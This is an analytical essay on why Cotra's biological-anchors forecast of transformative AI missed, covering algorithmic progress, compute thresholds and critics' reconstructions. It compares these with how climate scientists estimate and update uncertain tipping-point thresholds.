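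The figures for the growth that forecasters expected differ more. Going from 1e27 to 1e36 FLOP takes 23 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and 16 years at 3.6-fold. The lower rate agrees with Davidson's settings, which imply nearly twofold growth in physical compute and about 1.2-fold in software, and with Cotra's long-run rates, which give about 2.3-fold overall. Alexander's 3.6 may allow for the faster rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, or he may have mistakenly repeated his figure for the actual growth of physical compute.

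Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in yearly growth, measured in OOMs, with Alexander's figures, but only a little over half with Crox's. Crox's figures also imply that Davidson's settings for physical compute were much too slow. Alexander's praise for the spending and hardware forecasts therefore fits Cotra's level for 2025 better than Davidson's growth rates.

Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. With those numbers alone, the model gave late 2034. Reaching 2030 also required the lower threshold, so Crox's work doesn't support the conclusion that the trend explains nearly everything.

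Alexander's main argument about the threshold is that Cotra's stranger hypotheses hardly matter. He argues that keeping only the hypothesis of a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates, because the higher and lower hypotheses cancel out. That holds for the median, since the hypothesis he keeps is near the middle of the mixture, but the earliest dates depend mostly on the hypotheses he would drop.

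A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that the cancellation is not reassuring. It compares Cotra to an economist who gives reasonable central forecasts for growth but also gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and a 10% chance to aliens sharing their technology. Even if the extremes cancel, a prime minister would stop trusting the rest of the forecast.

According to the reply, the product of five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two is typically off by less than a factor of five, because some guesses are too high and others too low. This cancellation doesn't help if one guess is off by a factor of a million, and Cotra's horizon length alone ranges over eight orders of magnitude.

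This is a fair criticism of the method, but the reply also states that Cotra got the compute requirement "seriously wrong", without an observation to support it. The first table shows that her date could be twenty years too late even if her threshold is exactly right.

Alexander goes further and tries to rule out some of the hypotheses, arguing that the "seconds" version must be wrong because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But this confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon length. If a model trained mostly on short-horizon data can do tasks that take hours, that is evidence for her short-horizon hypothesis. The median requirement under that hypothesis is 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Assuming software progress of threefold a year, the largest known training run of 2025 was still about two orders of magnitude short of it.

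### What the early critics saw

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. The model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if hardware prices fell no further, and 52% if they fell by almost three orders of magnitude. Cotra's full forecast gave 78%.

A defender of the report replied that this was normal for a distribution spread over about 20 orders of magnitude of compute, since each order of magnitude adds roughly 5 percentage points of probability. That answers the charge that the results make no sense. Hardware prices have also turned out to matter less than Nostalgebraist expected, because the limits he worried about are decades away.

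Nostalgebraist's general complaint was that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs. One of his examples, the algorithmic forecast, turned out to be the important one. He pointed out that it rested on one paper about image classifiers, although, as Alexander acknowledges, he gave it as a secondary example.

Marius Hobbhahn, later at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rebuilt Cotra's forecast in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). His best guess for the median was 2036, compared with 2052 in the original. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5. He was right to assume faster progress, but his rate is only 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, far below Epoch AI's.

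Much of Hobbhahn's shift came from the threshold. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation, while Hobbhahn assumed about a third. He argued that people learn from limited data and can't learn in parallel, so they may need larger brains than a machine would. Because the brain estimate enters Cotra's formula twice, this change of 1.5 orders of magnitude lowers the neural-network requirements by about 2.7 orders of magnitude. At Hobbhahn's growth rates, that accounts for about six of the sixteen years, so his early median wasn't a clean test of the trend either.

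Hobbhahn made one change in the other direction, assuming slower hardware progress. He later withdrew it because he had measured chips at a higher numerical precision than AI developers use. By the end of 2023, he thought that even his aggressive version, with a median of 2032, was too conservative.

He also objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for hardware and algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had similarly argued that moderate uncertainty about the fixed inputs would make the final distribution much wider. Alexander agrees and suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial.

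The objection is correct, but distributions probably wouldn't have fixed the forecast. The studies Cotra consulted implied that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 13 to 36 months, or progress of 1.3 to 1.9 times a year. A range covering all of that evidence would still have excluded threefold progress a year. To include it, she would have had to allow for the possibility that every available study had measured the wrong kind of progress. The variance formula showed that this extra width matters when the trend is as slow as hers.

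### An untested threshold

Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would reach about 1e29 FLOP in 2030. Assuming threefold software progress, the largest known training run reached that level in 2025. She gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of being attainable before 2030, so roughly 8% of her threshold distribution lay below that level. The 2025 systems did not transform the world, which rules out that 8% but does not test the rest of the distribution.

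Alexander notes that the corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". Current forecasters look at the same measurements of compute and algorithms, so their models and the corrected one should give similar dates. The match shows that the old model and the new ones are consistent, but they could all be wrong about the threshold.

Forecasters don't all agree on 2030 either. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and compute-based models centre on the 2030s, while the 2023 survey of AI researchers has a median of 2047. Cotra's original date looks about right when compared with that survey. Sarma and colleagues also warn that too few forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

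A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suggested that if Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander doubted this, since she had used the main study available at the time and most of her other inputs had held up. The commenter replied that her 2022 revision shortened the forecast through several changes that had little to do with algorithms, so she must have had considerable freedom in the original model. Nobody can settle this from the published numbers. But if she did choose the threshold partly with the date in mind, replacing only the trend would make the corrected forecast too early.

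## What do climate tipping points show about uncertain thresholds?

Climate scientists can also project an input without knowing exactly where its thresholds lie. They can estimate roughly how much a given path of emissions will warm the Earth, but they don't know how much warming would commit the Greenland ice sheet to melting away. They have published ranges for such thresholds for almost twenty years and have revised many of them.

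### What a tipping point is

Armstrong McKay (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, defines a tipping point as a level of warming beyond which change in some part of the climate keeps itself going and has large effects on the Earth. He compares it to pushing a ball up a seesaw. The ball rolls back if the pushing stops before the pivot, but once past the pivot it keeps rolling by itself. An ice sheet can behave like this because melting lowers its surface into warmer air. Tipping can be slow, since a large ice sheet may take a thousand years or more to disappear.

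Scientists usually state a tipping point's threshold as a rise in global average temperature above the pre-industrial level. They give a range because computer models leave out some important processes, measurements often cover only a few decades, and evidence about ancient climates is indirect.

Some candidates turned out to have no threshold. An influential list from 2008 included Arctic summer sea ice, but later research found that the ice shrinks as the Earth warms, with no temperature beyond which the loss sustains itself. Someone can still pick a point on that curve, such as the first summer without ice, just as Davidson picked 20% of cognitive tasks. That threshold comes from a definition, so better measurements of the ice won't reveal a sharper one.

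### Upper and lower probabilities

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked scientists how likely certain tipping points were under three warming paths running to 2200. The paths had less than 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and more than 4 °C of warming above the level of 2000. The main results cover five events:

- a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north
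- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- the loss of at least half of the Amazon rainforest
- a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions in the Pacific

Of the 52 scientists who took part, 43 gave probabilities and nine declined. Each scientist answered only for events they knew about, so each event had between 10 and 16 estimates. They estimated the probability that warming would trigger a change, meaning start it or make it inevitable. The change didn't have to be complete by 2200, because an ice sheet might not finish melting until long after that.

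Kriegler and colleagues thought the evidence was too poor for a single number, so they asked each scientist for a lower and an upper probability. These can be understood as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if Greenland's ice sheet tips. A person's lower probability is the most she would pay for the ticket, and her upper probability is the least she would sell it for. Someone who is sure the probability is 30% would buy below 30 cents and sell above it. Someone with less evidence might buy only below 10 cents and sell only above 70. Someone who knew nothing would give 0% and 100%, and would refuse to bet at any price in between.

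This differs from putting a probability distribution over the probability itself. A bettor who does that and then maximises her expected winnings will use the distribution's average, so she bets as if she had started with that single probability. Cotra's weights lost information in this way. She put 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute, but could see how someone might say a third. Her forecast uses only the 80%, and readers can't recover the lower figure from the result. Giving a lower probability of 33% and an upper one of 80% would have kept both, but the forecast would then have had a range of probabilities for every date.

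The scientists' probability intervals were very wide, and a third of them covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 100%. For the lowest warming path, 71% of the answers put the lower bound at zero, compared with 10% for the highest path.

Kriegler and colleagues then combined the answers of the best-qualified experts for each event. They had no good way to decide whose answers deserved more weight, so they varied the weights to find the lowest combined probability. The probability of triggering at least one of the five events was at least 16% for medium warming and at least 56% for high warming. With equal weights, the figures were 36% and 69%. The upper probabilities were close to 100%, so they were uninformative.

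Together, experts who were individually close to ignorance still produced a useful bound in one direction. Karnofsky wanted to use the biological anchors report in much the same way. But the bound depends on who answered, and scientists who worry about tipping points may have been more willing to take part. Being asked about a catastrophe can also make it seem more likely. An expert could guard against this by giving a lower probability of zero, which is why Kriegler and colleagues relied on the lower figures.

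### Minimum, central and maximum thresholds

Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues reviewed more than 220 papers in *Science*, combining studies of ancient climates, observations and models. They identified 16 parts of the climate system with tipping points and estimated a minimum, a central and a maximum threshold for each.

Armstrong McKay calls tipping "possible" when warming is between the minimum and central estimates of the threshold, and "likely" when it is above the central estimate. At the 1.1 to 1.2 °C of warming reached by 2022, five tipping points were already possible, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. At 1.5 °C, four of the five become likely and another five become possible. At about 2.6 °C, the warming he expected from the policies of the time, seven are likely and six possible.

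These estimates are much lower than earlier ones. In the 2008 assessment, most thresholds were around 3 to 5 °C. For Greenland, Kriegler and colleagues quote a range of 1.9 to 4.6 °C from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger ‘multiple’ tipping points* (Tandon, 2022) reports that the 2022 review put the minimum at 0.8 °C. The review's central estimate was no higher than 1.5 °C, which is below the bottom of the old range. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the IPCC's range was for the point at which the surface of the ice sheet loses more ice by melting than it gains from snow. But anyone who had treated 1.9 °C as a safe lower limit would have been misled.

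The revision matters for AI because a forecaster often has to decide where a threshold distribution starts and ends. Scientists can visit and measure the physical system behind Greenland's thresholds, yet the estimated range moved by more than half its width in 15 years.

The review's ranges are not probability distributions, and they do not specify how much probability lies between the minimum and the maximum or outside them. Sebastian Bathiany, a climate researcher who was not involved, told Tandon that nobody should read the ranges as a statistical assessment and that the uncertainties were still too large for quantitative statements. Armstrong McKay himself called the work "inevitably subjective".

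### From a range to a probability

*High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies* (Deutloff, Held and Lenton, 2025) converts each tipping point's threshold range into a probability distribution. It treats the minimum, central and maximum thresholds as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, then uses software to fit 17 standard types of distribution to them and select the closest fit.

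For each of five emission scenarios, Deutloff and colleagues simulated 5,000 possible paths of global temperature up to the year 2500. The paths differ because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. For each simulation, they also drew a threshold for every tipping point, then counted how often the temperature exceeded it. This is the rule F(c(t)) averaged over many paths, with temperature in place of effective compute.

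The study used two rules for when a system tips. Under the first, it tips as soon as the temperature passes its threshold. Under the second, it tips only if the average temperature between 2400 and 2500 is above the threshold, so exceeding it temporarily doesn't cause tipping. If tipping points don't affect one another, the true probability should lie between the two results. The table gives the averages over all 16 tipping points.

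| Emissions | Tips only if warming lasts | Tips at once |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (SSP1-1.9) | 11% | 26% |
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 26% | 37% |
| Medium (SSP2-4.5) | 62% | 64% |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 91% | 91% |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 95% | 95% |

The medium scenario, with a median warming of 2.8 °C in 2100, is closest to current policies. The choice between the two ways of counting hardly matters in this scenario, because the temperature keeps rising in most simulations. It matters a lot in the lowest scenario, where the temperature peaks this century and then falls.

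The path of emissions strongly affects the probability of crossing climate tipping points, even though the thresholds are very uncertain. Moving from medium to low emissions cuts the average probability from 64% to 37%. Stopping compute growth early would likewise make crossing a capability threshold much less likely, however wide the threshold distribution is.

For the medium scenario, the results are mostly higher than the earlier survey's. The survey figures in this comparison are averages that other researchers later derived from its intervals.

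| Tipping point | Survey of experts | Derived from threshold ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 22% | 39% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 52% | 93% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 34% | 96% |
| Amazon rainforest | 48% | 44% |

Deutloff and colleagues attribute the increases mainly to evidence published since the survey, such as observed ice loss in Greenland and West Antarctica. That is probably right, but their method also accounts for some of the increase. The fitted curve for West Antarctica reaches its 95th percentile at 2.3 °C, although the review's maximum is 3 °C. If the upper part of the probability were spread evenly between a central estimate of 1.5 °C and that maximum, the chance of tipping at 2.3 °C would be about 74% instead of 95%. Deutloff and colleagues acknowledge the poor fit and accept it because the percentiles are speculative.

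The distributions also assume that every tipping point exists, though some may not. The review had only low confidence in the one for permafrost collapse. A scientist asked directly for the probability of tipping can allow for this doubt, but converting a temperature range into a distribution that sums to one removes it. Cotra avoided this mistake by reserving 10% probability for the possibility that none of her hypotheses supplied enough compute.

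### Degrees, orders of magnitude and years

How precisely a threshold range predicts a date depends on how long the input takes to cross it. A range of 2 °C therefore doesn't necessarily give a more precise date than a range of 15 OOMs, even though it sounds much narrower.

The review's range for West Antarctica is 1 to 3 °C. The Earth would have to warm by an average of about 0.2 °C a decade from 2022 to reach 2.8 °C in 2100.

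| Uncertain threshold | Width of the range | Speed of the input | Time to cross the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 2 °C | 0.2 °C a decade | 100 years |
| AI capability, fast growth | 15 OOMs | 1 OOM a year | 15 years |
| AI capability, slower growth | 15 OOMs | 0.4 OOMs a year | 37.5 years |

In years, the climate range is several times as wide as the compute range, but it is much narrower when both are expressed as factors of the input. Warming is roughly proportional to the logarithm of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and a common estimate is 3 °C per doubling. Ignoring other gases and the delay before the oceans warm, the 2 °C range for the West Antarctic threshold corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in carbon dioxide, or 0.2 OOMs. AI forecasters may be unsure by a factor of 1e15 in compute. The climate forecast spans more years because carbon dioxide grows much more slowly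 than compute.

The variance formula for AI dates divides by speed in the same way, so a forecaster can't judge a threshold distribution by its width alone. If compute grew tenfold every twenty years, a range of fifteen OOMs would span 300 years and be almost useless for setting a date. If compute grew tenfold each year, the same range would span 15 years, which a government might plan for. But a range crossed in 15 years also leaves much less time to respond than one crossed in a century, so a narrower range of dates isn't necessarily more reassuring.

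Converting thresholds to dates works only while the input keeps growing. If the world stops warming at 2 °C, it never reaches thresholds above 2 °C, so they have no date. Similarly, the table's last row holds only if developers can keep raising effective compute for almost four decades, which would take far more money and electricity than anyone has committed.

### Learning from warming that tipped nothing

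*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) calculates the best carbon tax over time for a policymaker who learns about a climate threshold as the Earth warms. She starts by giving every temperature between the present level and an upper bound the same chance of being the threshold. Whenever the world reaches a new temperature without tipping, she truncates this distribution to rule out the temperatures already reached, as an AI forecaster does when a larger model still lacks the capability. A working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), describes the method at length.

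If T is the temperature now, T′ the next one and U the upper bound, the chance of tipping on the way from T to T′ is

h = (T′ − T) / (U − T).

In the standard version, U is 4.27 °C and the expected threshold in 2005 is 2.5 °C, which puts the starting temperature at about 0.7 °C. The next 0.1 °C of warming has a 2.8% chance of triggering a tipping point. If the world reaches 2.5 °C safely, half of the range has been ruled out, so the next 0.1 °C has a 5.6% chance. Each safe step makes the next one riskier, as with a log-uniform distribution over compute.

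Wiskich (2019) uses similar assumptions and also considers a policymaker who doesn't learn. At 2.5 °C of warming, she would still use her original distribution and put the risk of tipping in the next 0.1 °C at 2.8%, half of what it should be.

In the standard version of Lemoine and Traeger's model, the possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide to as much as $14, and lowers peak warming from 3.3 °C to as little as 2.8 °C. With an upper bound of 3 °C on the threshold, the tax rises to as much as $16.50. It falls towards its level without a tipping point as the bound increases.

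Lemoine and Traeger widen the range of possible thresholds only at the top, so their result does not show that greater ignorance justifies doing less. Moving the upper bound from 3 to 9 °C raises the expected threshold from 1.9 to 4.9 °C, which makes the policymaker more optimistic as well as less certain. To test the effect of ignorance alone, they would have to widen the range around the same average. Forecasters who extend a compute distribution upwards to be cautious make the same change, and it lowers the probability they give to reaching the threshold in the next few years.

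Lemoine and Traeger also gave the policymaker an extra dislike of probabilities that nobody knows well. In the version of the model they used to test this, even an extreme dislike raised the 2015 tax by only 6%. It raises the tax in their model because the chance of tipping in any one year is low. If the chance were high enough and costly to reduce, the policymaker might prefer to save her money for the world after tipping. So although lower and upper probabilities describe the experts' knowledge more accurately, they may not change a decision much. The yearly chance of crossing an AI threshold may be ten times as high, so this result may not apply to AI.

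Economists have started to borrow these models for AI. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes the danger of catastrophe depend on AI capability and accumulated safety knowledge.

### When a crossing takes decades to show

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the policymaker learns at once whether the world has tipped, but real ice sheets respond far too slowly for that. Armstrong McKay estimates that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would have to spend a few decades above their thresholds before tipping began, and that their collapse would then take hundreds to thousands of years. So the fact that an ice sheet is still large doesn't show that its threshold is above today's temperature.

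This is why his review lists five tipping points as possible at 2022 levels of warming. Their thresholds may already lie below the current temperature. Deutloff and colleagues likewise assign some probability to thresholds at temperatures the world has already passed, whereas Lemoine and Traeger assign none. Their assumption is reasonable for coral reefs or for the sinking of cold water in the Labrador Sea, which could collapse within about a decade, but for ice sheets it rules out a serious possibility.

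A simple calculation shows how much a delay matters. Suppose the world has warmed to 2 °C at 0.2 °C a decade, and a crossing takes 30 years to become visible. The lack of visible change then rules out only thresholds below 1.4 °C, the temperature of 30 years earlier. With Lemoine and Traeger's uniform distribution up to 4.27 °C, the chance that the threshold already lies behind us is

(0.2 × 3) / (4.27 − 1.4) ≈ 21%.

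The numerator is how fast the input rises multiplied by the delay. For AI, suppose the largest run has reached 1e27 FLOP, compute grows by 1 OOM a year, and people need a year to discover what a new model can do. They can rule out thresholds only up to 1e26. If the rest of the distribution is log-uniform from there to 1e41, the chance that developers have already crossed the threshold is 1/15, or about 7%. A year's delay in testing AI therefore loses a third as much information as 30 years' delay in observing an ice sheet.

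Warming also lags behind emissions, which changes the best policy. In a version of Lemoine and Traeger's model without this lag, the policymaker lets the temperature rise to a certain level and holds it there for most of a century, because she knows that level is safe. With the lag, she can't do this efficiently. By the time the temperature stops rising, carbon dioxide in the air is already falling, and holding the temperature steady would usually mean increasing emissions again. An AI developer could stop more precisely at the largest training run that had proved safe, since each run starts only when someone decides to start it. But better algorithms would keep raising the effective compute that the same chips provide.

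Measurements can be noisy as well as late. Tankov (2025) models a society that is reluctant to cut emissions before the climate tips and can't tell for certain whether it has tipped. The best policy then alternates between strong and weak efforts as people's estimate of the danger rises and falls. AI developers may face something similar if one test suggests a dangerous capability and the next one doesn't.

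Noise also makes it hard to estimate a tipping date from past observations. The Atlantic overturning circulation has weakened by about 15% over 50 years, according to Armstrong McKay, but scientists can't yet clearly separate this decline from natural variation. Extending the decline in a straight line to zero assumes that it is real and will continue at the same rate. Even then, the result would be the date on which the circulation stops, and the tipping point may come much earlier. Researchers have also found possible warning signs of instability in Greenland and the Amazon, but such records are often too short to establish a trend.

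METR's estimates of the longest time horizons are unreliable too, but researchers can fix this more quickly for AI than for the climate. They can write longer tasks and test old models on them, if the developers keep those models available, whereas climate scientists can't measure the Atlantic of 1900 with modern instruments.

### How far the comparison holds

Climate scientists have better evidence about thresholds than AI forecasters do, partly because they can use physical models to calculate how heat moves through ice and water. AI researchers can fit a curve that relates compute to errors in predicting text, but they have no theory of which errors a model has to stop making before it can do research.

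However, the physical models are weakest on tipping points. Armstrong McKay notes the IPCC's finding that these models make the Atlantic circulation too stable. At the time of the 2009 survey, ice sheet models could not estimate how likely the West Antarctic ice sheet was to disintegrate. Physical models still give climate science an advantage, but a smaller one than their success in predicting average temperatures suggests.

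Climate scientists can also study past episodes. For example, the size of the Greenland ice sheet during the last warm period between ice ages is evidence about how much warming it can survive. AI forecasters have no earlier case of a machine crossing the threshold. Their nearest substitute is the human brain, but its design may be too different from a machine's to provide much evidence.

Finally, global temperature can be measured directly, whereas effective compute has to be inferred from how well models perform. Climate thresholds are stated in degrees, and scientists know the present global temperature to within a small fraction of the threshold ranges. Estimates of software progress since 2020 differ so much that the same physical training run could fall anywhere across several orders of magnitude of effective compute.

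On the other hand, AI researchers can do experiments that would be impossible with the climate. They can repeat a training run hundreds of times, as Zhao and colleagues did with small models, whereas there is only one Greenland ice sheet. The partial successes of a series of ever larger models also show how close a capability threshold is, much better than the loss of 1% of an ice sheet shows how close it is to tipping.

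This evidence would justify narrower threshold distributions for AI if forecasters knew how to extrapolate from small models and short tasks to the capability they care about. So far they don't. The Direct Approach has an 80% range of about 18 orders of magnitude, even though it rests on a well-measured scaling law. But researchers could test such extrapolations much faster than climate scientists could observe another ice sheet crossing its threshold.

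The two fields also differ in how strongly crossing one threshold affects the approach to the next. Deutloff and colleagues included the greenhouse gases that the Amazon and thawing permafrost would release. In the medium scenario, these gases add about 0.2 °C to median warming by 2300 and raise the average probability of tipping by only 3 percentage points. The extra warming could reach 0.9 °C in unlucky cases, and tipping points may affect one another in other ways the simulations leave out. Still, human emissions largely determine how fast the temperature approaches the next threshold, so scientists can project the temperature first and then apply the threshold distributions.

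In Davidson's model, by contrast, crossing the lower thresholds makes effective compute grow faster, because AI takes over part of the research. A forecaster who copied the climate method and fixed the path of effective compute in advance would leave out this acceleration. If partial automation speeds up research as much as Davidson expects, the forecaster's dates for the higher thresholds would be years too late.
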